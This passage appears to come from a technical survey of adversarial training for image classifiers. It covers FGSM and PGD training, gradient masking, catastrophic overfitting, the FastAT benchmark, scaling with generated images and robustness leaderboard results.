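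Tramèr and colleagues tested that network and found that it resisted only one-step examples computed on the network itself. Its error rate was 22.0% on clean images, 26.6% on those examples, and 36.3% on one-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker without access to the network did better than one with access, as in the small discrepancy on MNIST two years earlier.

An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of one-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained version. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the attack itself. This effect is called gradient masking, because the gradient no longer points towards adversarial examples even though they still exist.

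If the gradient is misleading only very close to the original image, an attacker can step away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed such an attack:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

A one-dimensional example shows why taking a random step first helps. Suppose the loss has a slope of −1 while the perturbation d is between −0.05 and 0.05, and a slope of +1 everywhere else. With ε = 1, the worst perturbation is d = 1, which raises the loss by 0.90. Because the slope at d = 0 is negative, FGSM jumps to d = −1 and lowers the loss by 0.90. An iterative attack with two steps of 0.5 moves to −0.5, where the slope is positive, and then returns to 0. A random step of 0.5 in either direction leaves the region of negative slope, and a gradient step of 0.5 then ends at 0 half the time and at the worst case, d = 1, the other half.

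On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than a gradient first step. On the ordinary Inception v3, the attack with two gradient steps was more effective, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the attack with the random step.

An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on this stronger one-step attack was still vulnerable to PGD. It correctly classified over 90% of the one-step examples but only 18.0% of PGD-20 examples.

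"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" proposes ensemble training, which takes some perturbations from other, fixed networks. This restored useful gradients, and two gradient steps again made a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step. For Inception v3, the worst error rate on adversarial examples made on networks that had played no part in the training fell from 40.8% with single-step training to 33.4% with the largest ensemble. Error on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. The networks remained vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks, so ensemble training defends only against black-box attackers.

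*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found gradient masking in a wide network on CIFAR-10 by comparing the losses under one-step and iterative attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for Inception v3. Late in adversarial training with FGSM, the PGD loss at ε = 8/255 was far higher than the FGSM loss. When the network was trained with PGD instead, the two losses stayed close throughout.

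Testing FGSM-trained models mainly with FGSM therefore shows little about their robustness, but the practice continues. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM both to train its hardened models and as the primary gradient-based test. It finds that the hardened models resist FGSM better, but this would be expected whether they became robust or merely masked their gradients.

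### A random start revives FGSM training

For several years most researchers dismissed FGSM training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a small change could make it work. They started each attack at a random point in the box, took one FGSM step and clipped the result back to the box. They trained CIFAR-10 networks this way at ε = 8/255 and tested them with a strong attack, PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

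| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original input | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. They based this on a comparison with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network and a weaker test attack. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD training themselves with the same speed-ups, the resulting network beat their best FGSM-trained network by 4.6 points. Their evidence that FGSM training saves time is stronger. FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in about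 6 minutes, compared with about 17 minutes for PGD training.

"Fast Is Better Than Free" also ruled out gradient masking for small MNIST networks by computing their exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 instead of relying on an attack. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. This calculation requires too much computation for CIFAR-10 networks, and MNIST is unusually easy to defend. On ImageNet, FGSM training reached 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours, but the paper compared this only with another fast training method, not with PGD training.

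The final value of a single pixel helps show why the random start and the step size matter. In this example, the loss rises with the pixel's value, and the random start changes that value by anywhere from −8/255 to 8/255.

- A step of 8 takes it to between 0 and 16. Clipping puts half of all such pixels at the edge, 8, and leaves the rest spread between 0 and 8.
- A step of 10 puts 62.5% at the edge and the rest between 2 and 8.
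- A step of 16 puts every pixel at the edge, whatever the start. So does a step of 8 from the original input.

The two versions that failed are the ones that train only on the corners of the box. Wong and colleagues argued that the network then becomes robust only at the corners. As evidence, they showed that when PGD attacked a failed network, many of the perturbations it found lay between the centre and the edge, while on a robust network most lay near the edge.

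The random step of Tramèr and colleagues has the same defect, because it leaves each pixel changed by only −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with it using ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed completely. Their own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

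Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller, and that the randomness itself is unimportant. In the pixel calculation, the average change is 6 with a step of 8, about 6.9 with a step of 10, and 8 in both failed versions, which also fits this explanation. A smaller step stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear. On this view, the random start only delays the failure, and a larger budget or longer training can bring it back.

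### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues noticed that the failed networks first became fairly robust, then lost all their robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), even on the images they had trained on. They named this catastrophic overfitting. To counter it, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell. This raised the accuracy against PGD of FGSM training from the original input from 0.00% to 38.86%, though clean accuracy was 14 points lower because training had stopped early.

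In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM examples and saved its weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Between two successive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under FGSM stayed high, so the problem was not visible in the training loop. Robust accuracy under a weak PGD attack, with three steps of 2/255, was just as misleading at 86%.

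In the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the FGSM perturbation and a PGD perturbation dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. A cosine of 1 means two directions agree, and 0 means they are unrelated. FGSM had stopped producing adversarial examples, so from then on the network was in effect training on harmless images.

Teymourian and colleagues found that such a network is robust to FGSM only at particular step sizes. After training at ε = 8/255, FGSM accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a smaller step of 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2016, when they began to vary ε for each image.

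There is less agreement about why training moves towards such a network. Pan attributes it to drift. He blended the weights of the collapsed network with a running average of earlier weights in different proportions. Between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy disappeared. The training loss therefore does little to prevent or reverse the collapse. However, the accompanying theory is informal, and the drift in plain FGSM training seems to have a consistent direction, which random wandering alone would not produce.

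*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in training data that makes a model give a chosen answer, with the FGSM perturbation acting as the trigger. This resembles label leaking and would explain why a collapsed network can score higher on FGSM examples than on clean images. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns what the network learns and the other why training fails to prevent it.

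Some warning signs appear before the collapse. Pan found that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined for 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell. Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients before and after the FGSM step to adjust the step size. In their example, the agreement between these gradients began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. A check once per epoch would miss both signals, because an epoch on CIFAR-10 has nearly 400 batches.

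### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to the shape of the loss inside the box. They showed that it can occur in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it does not require a very deep or oversized network. Even one filter can make the loss highly nonlinear around an image.

Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

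where η is a random point in the box and λ sets the strength. If the loss is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. For gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is 0.96 and the penalty is small. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) the cosine is 0, and FGSM would push the first feature in opposite directions from the two points. Keeping the gradients aligned keeps the single step accurate, so FGSM training also works at larger budgets. The drawback is cost, because the weight update now has to differentiate the gradients themselves.

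N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, gets a similar result with almost no extra computation. It adds more random noise than the budget allows, takes the FGSM step from there, and does not clip the result back to the budget. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, for example, a pixel can end up anywhere from ε against the direction of the step to 3ε along it. The training examples vary in their distance from the original image, so curving the loss surface at one fixed distance is not enough to lower the training loss. The attacker in the final test still has a budget of ε.

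### The FastAT Benchmark

By 2026 there were about twenty fast methods, and their published scores came from different networks, training schedules and amounts of data. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented these methods and standard PGD training in one codebase, making 21 entries. Every CIFAR network was a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255 with the same optimiser and image augmentation, and no extra data. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they used a closely related network. They ran each entry with three random seeds.

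After every epoch, the benchmark measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and keeps the best version of the network so far. The final tests include PGD with up to 50 steps and AutoAttack. The table gives average results for the main entries, with clean accuracy and training time for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Main idea | Clean | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
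|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step from the original input | 69.2% | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | more noise, no clipping | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | aligned gradients | 79.4% | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | random start, smoother convergence | 80.5% | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 1,824 |
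| FGSM-PGI | start from earlier perturbations | 79.7% | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 2,647 |
| LIET | removes label information | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | similar outputs on clean and attacked images | 81.0% | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 2,937 |
| SSAT | varies the size of the perturbation | 84.8% | 38.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% | 2,121 |
| ELLE | keeps the loss locally linear | 77.8% | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 2,943 |
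| PGD | several steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 6,954 |
| PGD-WA | several steps, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 |

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods come within half a point of the best PGD result with roughly 40% of the training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET matches the best PGD result. Differences of a few tenths of a point are no larger than the spread between seeds, so the ranking of the top methods means little. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET and three other entries, which is another reason for caution about the ranking.

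N-FGSM and GradAlign score about the same on CIFAR-10, but GradAlign takes nearly three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 seconds for PGD-WA, a multi-step method, so it lost the speed advantage that is the reason for using single-step training. However, the benchmark tests only one perturbation budget, and the main claim for GradAlign was about larger ones.

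A random start alone was unreliable. FGSM-RS averaged 43.1% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs, while most of the stronger methods varied by less than half a point. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, whereas the benchmark uses 100, which leaves more time for a collapse.

Testing with PGD alone would have favoured the single-step methods. On CIFAR-10, LIET beats PGD-WA by 56.0% to 54.2% under PGD-50 but is half a percentage point behind under AutoAttack. SSAT loses even more accuracy, falling from 51.5% under PGD-50 to 38.3% under AutoAttack.

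### Weight averaging and the choice of checkpoint

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. After each update, the copy's weights move 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so on CIFAR-10 they reflect roughly the last five epochs. But the benchmark lists PGD both with and without weight averaging, and the two entries differ by 6.2 points, which suggests that not every method used it.

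The likely explanation is that plain PGD is the only entry without averaging. It uses the least memory in all three of the benchmark's result tables, as expected if it alone kept no second copy of the weights. Pan's later paper also says that averaging rescued the benchmark's FGSM score. This evidence is not conclusive, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If this explanation is right, PGD-WA is the fair comparison for the single-step methods, and their lead of up to six points over plain PGD mostly reflects the averaging.

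Averaging also changes what the 37.3% for plain FGSM means. Pan found that the averaged copy held its PGD-10 accuracy at 44–46% while the network itself collapsed. He identified 11 collapses on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark's released records. The averaged copy also collapsed in four of them, 6 to 24 epochs later, but had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. Since the benchmark also keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last one, a method can collapse halfway through training and still get a respectable score. Someone who trained with plain FGSM for the full schedule and kept the final weights could get the 0.00% that Wong and colleagues measured.

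Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy can also select a collapsed network. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. With three runs, those figures fit two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. The same calculation for PGD-10 gives about 53% for the two good runs and 47% for the bad one. If so, the bad network scored only slightly lower than the others under PGD-10, but AutoAttack broke it almost completely. Pan documents two clear cases with another method, where the selected networks had about 92% clean accuracy and less than 8% under AutoAttack.

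Shared settings also don't suit every method equally well. NuAT is among the best on CIFAR-10 and among the worst on the other two datasets. The user must choose the strength of its penalty. Pan used a related penalty in his own method and found that the CIFAR-10 strength gave 11.2% on CIFAR-100, while a quarter of it gave about 26%. NuAT's low scores may therefore be due more to poor tuning than to a flaw in the idea. But a method that needs little compute loses some of that advantage if each new dataset requires a search for the right settings.

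### Fast training since the benchmark

Pan's November 2026 paper has the highest AutoAttack scores so far for fast training under the benchmark's rules. His method combines two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. It also checks PGD-10 accuracy after each epoch, and if this has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, it replaces the network's weights with their running average. Training takes about half as long as PGD training. The AutoAttack accuracies are:

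| Dataset | Best earlier fast method | Pan's method | PGD-WA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.10% | 50.45% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64% | 27.15% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.88% | 20.47% | 19.77% |

The reset matters most on CIFAR-10, where two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy without it and none of four collapsed with it. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is statistically consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The outcome is also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 reset the weights one epoch later and led to 7.9%, because the average was already partly damaged by then.

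The reset never triggered in the reported runs on the two harder datasets, and the gains there came from the penalties. Pan chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset, after trying more than ten combinations on CIFAR-100, but took the PGD-WA scores from the benchmark without tuning that method further. A lead of 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 is too small to show that single-step training outperforms PGD training.

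The reset also does not help plain FGSM training, because the average itself drifts towards the collapsed network. With the reset, plain FGSM training scored 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark's own score for FGSM.

Single-step training remains difficult at larger perturbation budgets. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe catastrophic overfitting as a frequent problem, and report that models lose more clean accuracy as the budget grows. The near-tie with PGD training holds for small images at ε = 8/255, but the benchmark provides no evidence about larger budgets or full-size ImageNet.

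## Experiments with multi-step training

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best robust accuracy from multi-step training has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to about 75%. The actual improvement is larger than the difference between these figures, because the recent one was measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the PGD attack used in 2017.

### The first PGD-trained networks

Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained networks at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They computed adversarial examples using each network's own gradients and also using other networks, including a copy trained the same way from different initial weights. For CIFAR-10, they also used a version trained without adversarial training.

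| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the target itself | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 (CIFAR-10) | the target itself | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 (CIFAR-10) | the target itself | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| FGSM | adversarially trained copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 (CIFAR-10) | adversarially trained copy | 96.0% | 64.2% |
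| FGSM | version with ordinary training | – | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | version with ordinary training | – | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, about eight percentage points higher than with adversarial training.

When the attacker uses the target model's own gradients, accuracy falls as the number of PGD steps rises, because PGD corrects its direction after each step and so reaches points with a higher loss. The loss levels off after a fairly small number of steps, so further steps lower accuracy less.

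Transferred examples do less damage because another network's gradient only partly matches the target's. On CIFAR-10, examples from the ordinary network lowered accuracy by less than two points. Testing the defence only with those examples would give a robust accuracy of about 86%, nearly twice the 45.8% under PGD-20.

Mądry and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which compares the true class's score with that of the strongest wrong class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8% after 30 steps of this attack, about the same as under PGD-20, although the attack could have found many errors that maximising cross-entropy can miss.

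### Where BIM fits

These experiments did not include BIM, but its results should be close to those of a single PGD run with the same step size and number of steps, because PGD runs from different starting points reached nearly equal losses.

A random start helps mainly when the attacker can run the attack more than once. On MNIST, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. BIM gains nothing from restarts because it follows the same path each time.

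*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tests all three attacks on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. With ordinary training, the network had 97.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 44.01% under FGSM, 0.76% under BIM and 0.27% under PGD-20, which is the expected order. However, an undefended network is a weak test of the difference between BIM and PGD, because both attacks bring its accuracy close to zero.

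The same network had 52.04% accuracy under PGD-10, which is higher than its accuracy under FGSM. Ten well-chosen steps should reduce accuracy more than one, so the step size or another setting was probably unsuitable. The number of steps alone is therefore not a reliable measure of a PGD attack's strength.

### TRADES, early stopping and weight averaging

Researchers first improved on the 2017 results without adding training data. Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with TRADES, whose loss includes a weighted term for stability under attack. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.1% to 56.6% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 84.9%.

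Another improvement came from stopping training earlier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, studied robust overfitting. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe this as robustness on test images getting worse during training while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable. Unlike a network with catastrophic overfitting, one with robust overfitting still resists PGD on its training images.

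The remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the version of the network that scores highest. Rice and colleagues found that this early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the newer training methods, so part of the apparent advantage of a method such as TRADES may come from when its training stopped.

Weight averaging helps even when researchers choose the best checkpoint. In Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points across the three datasets.

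### Larger networks and generated images

Schmidt and colleagues' theory suggests that robust learning needs much more data than ordinary learning, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers have enlarged the set with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. They train the diffusion model on the same 50,000 images, generate millions of new images across the ten classes, and run adversarial training on the original and generated images together.

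*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million generated images and reached 70.69% under AutoAttack. The best PGD entry in the FastAT Benchmark, which bans generated data, reached 50.5%. Network size also contributes to the 20-point gap, since the 2023 network was a WideResNet with 267 million parameters and the benchmark uses the much smaller ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues call the 2023 recipe arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting. A plausible reason is that a network that sees each image only a few times has less opportunity to memorise its perturbations.

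A larger network helps little without enough data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the 2023 network was too large for the computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%.

### How robustness grows with scale

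To find the best balance, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They varied image quality by using seven generator settings. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which, for perfect generated images, has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

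For high-quality images, the formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate. With 100 times more computation, the best network would be about 9 times larger and the best dataset about 11 times larger. Adding images helps less when they are poor. For the worst generator, a simpler fit gives a network 29 times larger but only 3.5 times as many images for the same increase in computation.

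Guided by these fits, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a larger network on 500 million image samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Another of their networks still reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, although the image generator had learned from the real ones.

The fits also suggest that scale alone will not solve the problem, because predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 high-end AI chips from 2024 would need 3,000 years to do this.

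These predictions extend far beyond the data, and the ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. Two of the three fits include a minimum loss, estimated at 0.55 and 0.56 for one of the better image generators. The third is a power law without a minimum, and it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, which is lower than both estimates. The evidence for slow progress at current scales is therefore stronger than the evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%.

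### Comparing the network with people

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a cause of the ceiling in the images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images, and then the clean versions. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right, and each did at least 21% worse on them than on the clean versions.

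If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. However, three researchers are a small sample. The attacks also targeted the network, and attacks designed against human vision might have fooled people more often, so 90.46% does not measure people's worst-case accuracy.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attacked picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class. A perturbation budget is supposed to leave the true class unchanged, but at ε = 8/255 this assumption failed for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and no classifier should be expected to give the original label for those images.

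Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, which leaves the network about 17 percentage points behind people. Invalid images explain much of the predicted ceiling, but people could still recognise most of the images that the network got wrong.

### The current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its entries with ordinary classifiers. These were the leaders in July 2026:

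| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Leading network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three leaders date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer models. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still gives Bartoldson and colleagues' result of about 74% as the state of the art on CIFAR-10. It may omit the slightly higher MeanSparse score because most of that model's robustness comes from earlier adversarial training.

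*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it removes small variations of a feature around its average value so that an attacker cannot exploit them. Within that range the output is constant and its gradient is zero, which could also make gradient attacks less effective. The 1.6-point gain over the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues achieved with training alone is therefore less certain than their score.

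Smaller networks are still improving too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary classifier can exaggerate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the two often have different architectures. When Bunzel compared networks of the same architecture, the robust ones had lower clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older models, and newer ones do better. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published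 in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Better networks and training have improved both clean and robust accuracy, but robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones.

### Vision transformers and pre-trained models

Most CIFAR-10 records come from convolutional networks, but transformers have done well on ImageNet. Their first results there depended heavily on the training recipe. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a ViT-B network trained for ten epochs with five-step PGD had 62.3% clean accuracy and 28.8% under AutoAttack. Changes to the training raised these to 69.1% and 34.6%. The best network in that study, a Swin-B transformer, had 74.4% clean accuracy and 38.6% under AutoAttack. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) cites another Swin-B with 75.1% clean accuracy and 47.4% under AutoAttack.

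Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, worked at a much larger scale, training a vision transformer with one billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. These images have captions instead of class labels, so a separate pre-trained language model converted the captions into numbers, and the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption. The network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, nearly nine points above the RobustBench leader in Bunzel's list. The comparison favours the larger model, since almost all the ImageNet entries on the leaderboard use no extra training data.

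More recent work starts from large models with ordinary pre-training. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues applied adversarial training to two networks with weights from DINOv3, a family of vision models trained on unlabelled images. They added four million generated images and a second training signal from a diffusion model. This signal trains the classifier to make its internal features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy version of the original. They report that the signal improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

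Diffusion features do not replace adversarial training. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on frozen features from a diffusion model and found it more robust than an ordinary network to small perturbations, but not competitive with an adversarially trained one. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, two classifiers built on diffusion features classified 82% and 88% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 5% and 2% under PGD-20.

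PGD training is also still used for the largest standard ImageNet networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four models, including ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255. As the title indicates, a model that resists these attacks does not necessarily sort images into categories as people do.

### The cost of training

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The factor is less than eleven (ten attack steps plus the weight update) partly because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for adversarial training in general, depending on the method.

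Training on generated data further increases the computation required. The 500 million samples in Bartoldson and colleagues' record run equal 10,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary run of 200 passes with the same network would need about 450 times less computation, because it would use 50 times fewer samples and a ninth of the computation per sample.

Wang and colleagues reduced the cost by dividing training into two stages. A long first stage uses small images, 112 pixels wide, and a one-step attack. A short second stage uses images 224 pixels wide and three-step PGD. They tested the design on ImageNet with a smaller transformer, ViT-B/16:

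| Change to the training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard two-stage design | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Full-size images in the first stage | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Three-step attack in the first stage | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| One-step attack in the second stage | 75.0% | 50.6% |

Using small images in the first stage cut its computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by about two points. Using three attack steps instead of one in that stage doubled its computation without improving robustness. The multi-step attack was useful only in the short second stage, where it raised accuracy under PGD-20 by about two points and lowered clean accuracy by two points. With this amount of computation, one-step attacks can therefore be enough for most of the training even on full-size ImageNet, although the comparison used PGD-20 and not AutoAttack.

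### Whether generated images flatter the scores

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that generated images may inflate robustness scores. A diffusion model that produces tens of millions of images will produce some that closely resemble test images, even if it has never seen the test set. They found that the generated sets were more similar to the test set than the original training data was, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most from generated data. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the most similar 1%, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

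The 1% result is striking but hard to interpret. One per cent of 50 million images is still 500,000, ten times the size of the original training set. Choosing those images by their similarity to the test set also uses information that a developer would not normally have. The result shows that close matches are especially useful, but not how much they contribute to the score in ordinary training on the full set.

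Similarity by itself does not make the robustness false, either. A very large collection of real photographs would also contain close matches to many test images, and a good generator should produce images like those the classifier will be used on. Generated images also help networks with provable robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports gains of up to eight points in certified accuracy, which cannot come from weak attacks or gradient masking. But these networks are tested on the same CIFAR-10 images, so the certificates do not resolve the objection about similarity.

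The objection matters most for images unlike those in CIFAR-10, because a network would have fewer close matches in the generated data to rely on. Testing the same networks on newly collected photographs, some with close matches in that data and some without, would show how well the record scores generalize.

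## Re-testing defences with stronger or better-tuned attacks

Several groups have re-tested published defences with better attacks, usually on the original models. A defence's designers choose the attacks for its first test and have little incentive to look for others once those fail. A re-test by someone trying to break the defence is stronger evidence, although it can only refute a claim of robustness, not prove it.

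Under stronger or better-tuned attacks, PGD-trained models have lost a few percentage points of their reported robustness, while many other defences have lost most or all of theirs.

### Nine defences from 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. All nine had evidence of robustness to white-box attacks but no formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

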